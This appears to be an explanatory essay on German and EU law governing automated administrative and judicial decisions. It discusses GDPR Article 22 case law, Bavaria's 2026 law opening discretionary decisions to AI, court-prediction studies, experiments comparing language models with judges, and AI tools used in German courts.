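Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation also limits automated decisions. It gives people the right not to be subject to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Hoffmann-Riem reads this as a prohibition that applies even if the person does not object, because its purpose is to keep people from becoming mere objects of a machine's decision.

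He nevertheless agrees with the legal scholars Thomas Hoeren and Maurice Niehoff that the article is a "blunt sword". It covers only burdensome decisions made without any human involvement, so an authority might escape it by having an official sign off on the result. It has exceptions for explicit consent, contracts and decisions authorised by law. People can demand "meaningful information about the logic involved", but under the regulation's preamble this should not harm trade secrets. The regulation also has no separate rules for learning systems.

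The Court of Justice of the European Union has since strengthened Article 22 in two cases about credit checks. The first, decided on 7 December 2023, concerned SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A person who had failed to get a loan wanted to know how SCHUFA had calculated their credit score. SCHUFA argued that it only supplied the score and that the lender made the decision. The court held that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise neither SCHUFA nor the lender would have had to answer for an automated decision. The court also confirmed, as Hoffmann-Riem had argued, that Article 22 contains a prohibition that applies without anyone having to invoke it individually.

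The SCHUFA ruling applies Article 22 of the GDPR to some decisions that count as algorithm-driven on the scale Hoffmann-Riem borrowed from the Data Ethics Commission, although the article had seemed to cover only algorithm-determined ones. By the same reasoning, an authority could hardly avoid Article 22 by adding an official who almost always follows the score. Courts would still have to establish how officials behave in practice, which is difficult to prove from a single file.

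In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, decided on 27 February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer a contract costing 10 euros a month after an automated credit check. The court held that the customer could demand an explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. A mathematical formula is not enough, because a layperson cannot understand it. Showing how far different data would have changed the result may be enough. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the disputed information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then weighs the interests involved.

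This largely answers the complaint about secret and unreadable algorithms where companies use them, but it offers fairly weak protection against the state. A legislature can authorise automated decisions as long as it provides suitable safeguards, and Germany has used that power in its rules on automated acts. The regulation also lets member states restrict the right to an explanation for purposes that include taxation. The commuter can rely on *Dun & Bradstreet* only as far as tax law leaves that right intact.

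In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22. The new text would list the cases in which automated decisions are allowed, instead of starting from a right not to be subject to them. It would also clarify that a company may automate a decision needed for a contract even if a human could have made it. Parliament and the Council would both have to agree. The proposal would mostly help companies, since the exception public authorities rely on, for decisions authorised by law, would stay much the same.

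### Bavaria opens discretion to AI

The reforms of 2026 have so far left the wording of section 35a unchanged. A federal act of 3 July, the Bundesgesetzblatt's *Gesetz für den Bürokratierückbau im Bereich des Bundesministeriums des Innern* (2026), changed many other provisions of the Administrative Procedure Act, mostly on electronic communication. The reform plan of the federal and state governments (Bund und Länder) would reverse the section's principle by the end of 2027, making automation lawful unless a statute forbids it.

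German states have their own administrative procedure acts, which their authorities also use when they carry out much of federal law. In July 2026 the Bavarian government introduced a bill, the *Fünftes Modernisierungsgesetz Bayern* (Bayerische Staatsregierung, 2026), that would let authorities use AI and fully automatic procedures unless other rules prevent it. The bill would also allow a machine to issue an administrative act entirely by itself. As introduced, it does not require special permission for each field or exclude discretionary decisions.

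Parliament passed the bill on 2 December 2026. The new sentences change a good deal in practice, although the government describes them as a clarification. Antenne Bayern's *Was darf KI?* reports that until now an official always had to make discretionary decisions. The government has not decided where to use the new power. Florian Herrmann, the head of the state chancellery, named funding and procurement, the approval of markets, and simple building permits as sensible places to start, according to the Bayerische Staatszeitung.

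The opposition raised objections similar to those Hoffmann-Riem might have made. Johannes Becher of the Greens called the law a "blank cheque" and wanted humans to decide wherever experience and tact matter. Horst Arnold of the Social Democrats predicted so many lawsuits that the law would merely shift the bureaucracy to the courts. Herrmann replied that AI lets decisions draw on more knowledge, and that courts also overturn decisions made by humans. He compared the critics to people who might have opposed e-mail in public offices 30 years ago.

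The comparison with e-mail is weak, because e-mail only transmits a decision that someone has made. Herrmann's point about human error is better, since a program that treats all applicants alike may well be fairer than an official who favours old acquaintances. The government gives the assurance that people can still go to court, but if the program itself is unfair, courts will have difficulty reviewing a discretionary decision that comes without real reasons.

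The bill refers to existing safeguards in Bavaria's Digital Act. Authorities must regularly check automatic systems for suitability, objectivity and economy, and must provide suitable controls and legal protection when they use AI. These safeguards go further than those Hoffmann-Riem found in section 35a, but the duties the Bayerische Staatsregierung lists do not include certification, logging or external testing, and their strength depends largely on what counts as "suitable".

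Bavarian authorities also need statutory permission to enforce a fully automated act immediately. A challenge will therefore often suspend an order to pay or to stop doing something. It does not help an organiser who has been automatically refused approval for a market, because suspending the refusal does not grant approval. Most of the uses that Herrmann named are of this kind.

The federal and state governments also plan to cut back the objection procedure, in which the administration reconsiders its own decision before a case goes to court. From the end of 2027, the procedure would apply in general administrative law only where a statute expressly requires it. Bavaria abolished it in many fields in 2007. When a decision is fully automated, an official may read the file for the first time only after an objection, so without the procedure that task would fall to a judge.

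## Predicting court rulings and automating judges

People considering a lawsuit over a tax assessment or a delayed flight want to know how the court is likely to rule. Lawyers have always judged this from experience, but software can now estimate it from past cases, a technique called legal prediction. Hoffmann-Riem accepts such estimates as an aid but has strong doubts about software that decides cases.

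### Forecasting a court from its past decisions

Hoffmann-Riem traces legal prediction, which digitalisation has revived, to the heyday of American legal realism in the 1920s. In *Quantitative Legal Prediction* (2013), the American legal scholar Daniel Martin Katz argued that lawyers make predictions all the time, for instance when a client asks whether a claim is worth pursuing. They can draw only on the cases they know, while a computer can learn from many thousands. Katz thought that forecasting decisions from the texts of earlier ones would be very difficult but possible.

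Hoffmann-Riem cites two studies that measured how well court rulings can be predicted. In 2017 Katz, Michael Bommarito and Josh Blackman tested a model on US Supreme Court decisions from 1816 to 2015. For each case, the model could use only information that existed before the ruling, such as the legal issue, the court below and the justices' earlier votes. It correctly predicted 70.2 per cent of about 28,000 outcomes and 71.9 per cent of about 240,000 individual votes. Over the last hundred years of the data, the model did only modestly better (nearly 5 per cent) than a simple rule that picks whichever outcome has recently been more common.

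Nikolaos Aletras and colleagues (2016) used the text of 584 judgments of the European Court of Human Rights. In half of them the court had found a violation. The program learned which words and topics went with a violation, and it classified 79 per cent of the cases correctly, compared with 50 per cent expected by chance. The facts of the case were the best predictor, but the court had written that account of the facts as part of the finished judgment. A real forecast would have to start from what the parties filed, which may describe the facts differently.

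Hoffmann-Riem values software that searches past decisions because it finds more material, and more varied material, than a person whose search depends partly on luck. It can also show which arguments have succeeded before and suggest new ways to read a rule. He thinks some of this work can be automated, but wants a human check when a case has unusual facts or calls for complex value judgments.

### Reaching a decision and justifying it

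Hoffmann-Riem's main objection to prediction rests on the distinction between making a decision (*Herstellung*) and presenting it (*Darstellung*), which Niklas Luhmann drew in a 1966 book on law and automation. The written reasons show that a result is legally defensible, but they do not describe how the judges arrived at it, and German courts do not publish such descriptions.

A system trained on judgments therefore learns only from the presentation. It misses the habits of a particular court, the outlook that lawyers acquire in training, informal ways of handling a case, and much of the context. Hoffmann-Riem does not regard these influences as illegitimate in themselves, so he counts their absence as a loss. The system may also miss what is special about the new case, or how the world has changed since the old ones. A lawyer who wants the courts to change their view needs an argument that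 the old judgments may not contain.

The study of the European court illustrates the problem well, since even the facts it used came from the presentation. The Supreme Court study fits less well, because its model did not use opinions as input and did account for who was on the bench. Hoffmann-Riem responds in a footnote that explaining rulings by the judges' characteristics still leaves out much that mattered, and notes that France has banned such analysis.

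A forecast can also be useful without reproducing the judges' reasoning. Suppose tenants have won 70 of 100 disputes of a certain kind, and nothing in the records distinguishes the 30 they lost. A program that always predicts a win for the tenant will be right about 70 per cent of the time, which helps a landlord who is considering a settlement. If the same program decided the next 100 cases, about 30 landlords would lose cases they would have won before a judge, because the program leaves out whatever would have persuaded the judge. The records would then show tenants winning 170 of 200 cases, and a new version trained on them would give tenants even higher odds of winning.

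Hoffmann-Riem calls the wider danger "digital neopositivism", a term he first used in an unpublished talk in 2016. By positivism he means an older, strict method of applying the law based on its text alone. Legal scholars regard overcoming it as an achievement. He fears it will return if developers treat rules that are open to interpretation as unambiguous to make them easier to program, putting suitability for computers before just results. He thinks a democratic state under the rule of law should not automate a decision if digital techniques cannot account for the variety of factors and their context, however much time automation would save. He leaves open whether AI will one day be able to account for these.

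### The case against automated judgments

German courts have long issued automated orders for payment (*Mahnbescheide*) at creditors' request. Lawyers find this unproblematic, partly because such an order is not yet enforceable. German law does not extend this automation further, for reasons Hoffmann-Riem finds understandable.

He reports many of the objections as other people's, without saying whether he shares them:

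- Automation would partly get round the guarantee of judicial independence.
- The constitution gives everyone a right to their "lawful judge", which some scholars read as a right to a human one.
- A program may fail to do justice in the individual case.
- Software built on old decisions would freeze the case law unless someone kept adapting it.
- If nobody can follow how a system reached its result, its reasons no longer do their job, and the losing party has less to attack on appeal.

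Hoffmann-Riem endorses other objections himself. Precedents do not formally bind German courts, so judges can respond when circumstances change, whereas software trained on earlier texts cannot do this without constant retraining. His doubts about machines weighing interests and about the power of outside developers also apply to courts. He shares the worry about training data and adds that Germany publishes fewer than 1 per cent of its court decisions.

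Judges who have the final say may still give in to the strong temptation to adopt an AI draft that looks plausible, even when nobody can check the steps behind it. Hoffmann-Riem points out that judges already copy passages from similar cases in the legal database Juris and may overlook how the cases differ. He also worries that when panels circulate drafts electronically instead of meeting, the other judges may approve whatever seems plausible.

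The presidents of Germany's higher regional courts and the Federal Court of Justice give two reasons why people tend to follow a machine's recommendation in *Grundlagenpapier KI 2026* (2026), their position paper on AI in the courts. The first is automation bias, the tendency to give the recommendation too much authority, even against one's own information. The second is the default effect, which also influences sceptics because changing an existing text feels like extra work. Requiring a human to decide does not remove either tendency.

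Hoffmann-Riem says the objections are debatable and some of the problems can be overcome. He has also conceded that software can keep a judge's hidden motives out of a decision. He expects overworked courts to press for at least partial automation, especially in standard cases.

### Experiments with language models

In his book, Hoffmann-Riem mentions American work on programs that would interpret legal texts and write reasons for a decision, but says these programs were still unproven. Language models now do both. Nobody has to turn "reliable" into a list of data fields for them, and they can take account of a letter explaining that an applicant's debts were caused by an illness. Much of his argument about coding therefore does not apply to them, though his argument about learning from judgments still does.

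In *Judge AI*, Posner and Saran (2025) repeated with OpenAI's GPT-4o an experiment that other researchers had run on 31 US federal judges. Participants decided a simulated appeal in an international war crimes case. The researchers varied whether the defendant came across as sympathetic and whether the lower court's decision agreed with precedent. Precedent strongly affected GPT-4o's decisions and sympathy did not, while the opposite was true of the judges. Law students who had taken part in the same experiment decided much as GPT-4o did.

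Posner and Saran (2025) then tried to make the model decide more like a judge. They asked it to predict how a panel of judges would rule and explicitly told it to consider sympathy, according to *The Role of AI in Judicial Decision-Making*, a summary drafted by an AI model and edited by them. The model's answers mentioned the sympathetic facts but treated them as legally irrelevant. The summary concludes that this formalism is embedded in the model's architecture. That conclusion is too strong, because failed prompts do not show what different training could achieve.

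Hoffmann-Riem could use this result as evidence either against the model or for it. The model lacked something important if a defendant's character is part of the context a good judge considers. But if character is irrelevant to an appeal on a point of law, the model kept out an improper motive, as he says software can. The experiment doesn't show which reading is right. Posner and Saran lean towards the first because they assume experienced judges are better at the job than students. The sample was also small, with an average of fewer than eight judges for each version.

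The result more clearly supports the worry about frozen case law. A model that follows precedent when experienced judges would not is a poor source of new case law. This matters more in Germany, where courts are freer to depart from earlier rulings.

Another experiment tested a more technical skill, working out which jurisdiction's law governs a dispute. *How Do AI 'Judges' Compare to Human Ones?*, the University of Chicago Law School's account of a lecture Posner gave in April 2026, reports that the human judges reached inconsistent results and sometimes made mistakes of fact or law, whereas the AI models applied the rules consistently and without error. Ability is now a reason to prefer AI for applying rules of this kind.

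Older models did worse on a harder test. *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad, Based on AI Attempting the Exam* (2025) tested several models on the qualifying exam for Poland's National Appeal Chamber. They averaged 72 per cent for factual correctness but stayed below 40 per cent for legal reasoning. Much stronger models have appeared since, so the scores are little guide to what AI can do now. But the examiners noted that the best drafts could look professional to a non-expert, so a judge relying on one would have had to find the faults in a draft that looked convincing.

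Models can also have their own biases. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) compared several models with human benchmarks. The models showed less of a halo effect, in which someone's prestige affects how everything else about them is judged, but more of the "virtuous victim" effect, the tendency to think better of people because someone has wronged them. Replacing a judge with a model may therefore reduce one bias while increasing another.

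### What better models can and cannot answer

Several of Hoffmann-Riem's objections concern what the technology can do, and these are now much weaker. A language model can read an entire case file, including the unusual facts. A court can include a new ruling with its question instead of retraining the model. Models also need fewer published judgments than he assumed, because they learn language and general knowledge from large amounts of other text. The shortage of published judgments still distorts what they learn, since the few decisions that courts publish may not be typical. Models also still lack access to informal practices that are not written down.

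Posner's lecture returns to the distinction between making a decision and presenting it, without mentioning Luhmann. Posner argues that AI learns the "official story" of law from written opinions, not the motives and institutional pressures behind them. Posner adds that a model's stated reasons may not be what produced its result.

If judges' written reasons do not describe how they decided, Hoffmann-Riem cannot reject a machine only because its reasons have the same flaw. He can still ask that the reasons be good enough for a higher court to test, and that someone be accountable for them. In cases that could go either way, Posner wants a human to flip the coin "so we can argue about it".

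Better models would not resolve the remaining objections, which concern legitimacy. Hoffmann-Riem himself writes that even where AI can find new interpretations, someone has to ensure that they have enough legal legitimacy. Article 92 of the constitution entrusts judicial power to "the judges", and the court presidents read this in the *Grundlagenpapier* to mean natural persons. They conclude that an algorithm may not make the final decision in a judge's place, and that letting it do so would also violate the right to a lawful judge. In their view, the right to be heard also rules out a fully automated trial, because the parties must be able to address the judge who decides.

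This is what German law requires, on the court presidents' reading, but it does not explain why the law should require it. The best reason they give is that someone who cannot follow the basis of a decision cannot take responsibility for it. They accept that this leaves room for AI as an assistant. Their example is an AI summary of an assault at a park bench. The German word *Bank* means both "bench" and "bank", and nobody can inspect the model to find out how it arrived at the right meaning. A judge can still use the summary and fully explain the judgment.

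Their position is stricter than Hoffmann-Riem's in one respect. He wants to distinguish cases by their complexity, which could leave the simplest ones to a machine. If only a natural person can be a judge, a case's simplicity makes no difference. But Article 92 does not cover the *Rechtspfleger*, court officers who handle many routine matters, so it does not prevent their work from being automated.

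### What German courts use in 2026

The best-known tools help with mass claims, where courts face thousands of similar files. OLGA, which the higher regional courts in Stuttgart and Karlsruhe developed with IBM, is in regular use for lawsuits over diesel cars. According to Spoenle (2026), in *Artificial intelligence in proceedings relating to the so-called ‘Dieselgate’ scandal*, it spares judges repetitive work and helps them classify the cases. FraUKe, a project at the Frankfurt local court, went further and helped to word judgments on air passengers' claims. It produced a demonstrator in 2022, and the project has ended. MAKI, which Lower Saxony leads, is still being developed and tested. It is meant to structure and summarise files and set the parties' arguments side by side.

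The tool closest to Hoffmann-Riem's worry is a pilot at the local court in Erding, which dismissed the Lithuanian claims company's suit. The tool uses data from the statement of claim to draft judgments in certain passenger cases. If a claims service brought such a case, software could prepare both the claim and the ruling.

Other programs address the shortage of published decisions. JANO and ALeKS remove personal details from judgments so that courts can publish more of them. In its answer to a parliamentary question, *Einsatz, Chancen und Risiken künstlicher Intelligenz in der Justiz* (Bundesregierung, 2026), the federal government says such tools already find more of the details that must be removed than people do by hand.

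A summary can influence a judgment as much as a draft does, because the judge may never notice an argument the summary omits. In June 2026, the state justice ministers addressed this in *KI-Einsatz im Zivilprozess effektiv gestalten* (Justizministerkonferenz, 2026). They want AI only to prepare decisions, not to make them, and they count the binding finding of facts as part of the decision. If a court intends to rely solely on a machine-made compilation of the parties' submissions, the parties must be able to check it and object. This is a better safeguard than telling judges to be careful, because each side has a strong interest in finding omissions, but it depends on the parties having the time and knowledge to look.

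The EU's AI Act classes systems that support judicial decisions as high-risk in principle. The Bundesregierung says the resulting duties include risk management, good data, documentation, human oversight and accuracy. These duties do not apply yet. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as the courts and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products, as the National Law Review reported that month in "EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force".

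As the *Grundlagenpapier* explains, the Act does not cover programs that only follow if-then rules written by people. One such program, FRIDA, helps judges at the Frankfurt local court write documents in traffic cases. This gap matters for Hoffmann-Riem's argument because his objections to coding are mainly about hand-written rules.

The court presidents add that, to protect judicial independence, court administrators may not require judges to use decision-support software, either directly or indirectly through staffing levels, efficiency targets or performance reviews. A judge who departs from the software's proposal should not have to justify this more than any other decision.

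That will be hard to maintain if the workload keeps growing. According to *„Die Ungeduld wächst“* in the newspaper Express, the German judges' association warned in November 2026 of a wave of AI-driven lawsuits and demanded quick help for the courts. Law firms already use AI while the courts lag behind. The federal government had said in May that it had no reliable figures showing an increase in AI-written submissions, so the size of the wave is uncertain, but the pressure for efficiency that Hoffmann-Riem predicted is real.

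Müller (2026) reports in *Richter KI* that a group of lawyers in the CSU, Bavaria's governing party, wants AI to start by processing simple proceedings such as traffic offences. Hoffmann-Riem thought partial automation might come in such standard cases. Under the court presidents' reading of the constitution, a human judge would still have to decide each one. Software could draft the decisions for a judge to approve, but automation bias is strongest where people routinely make many similar decisions.
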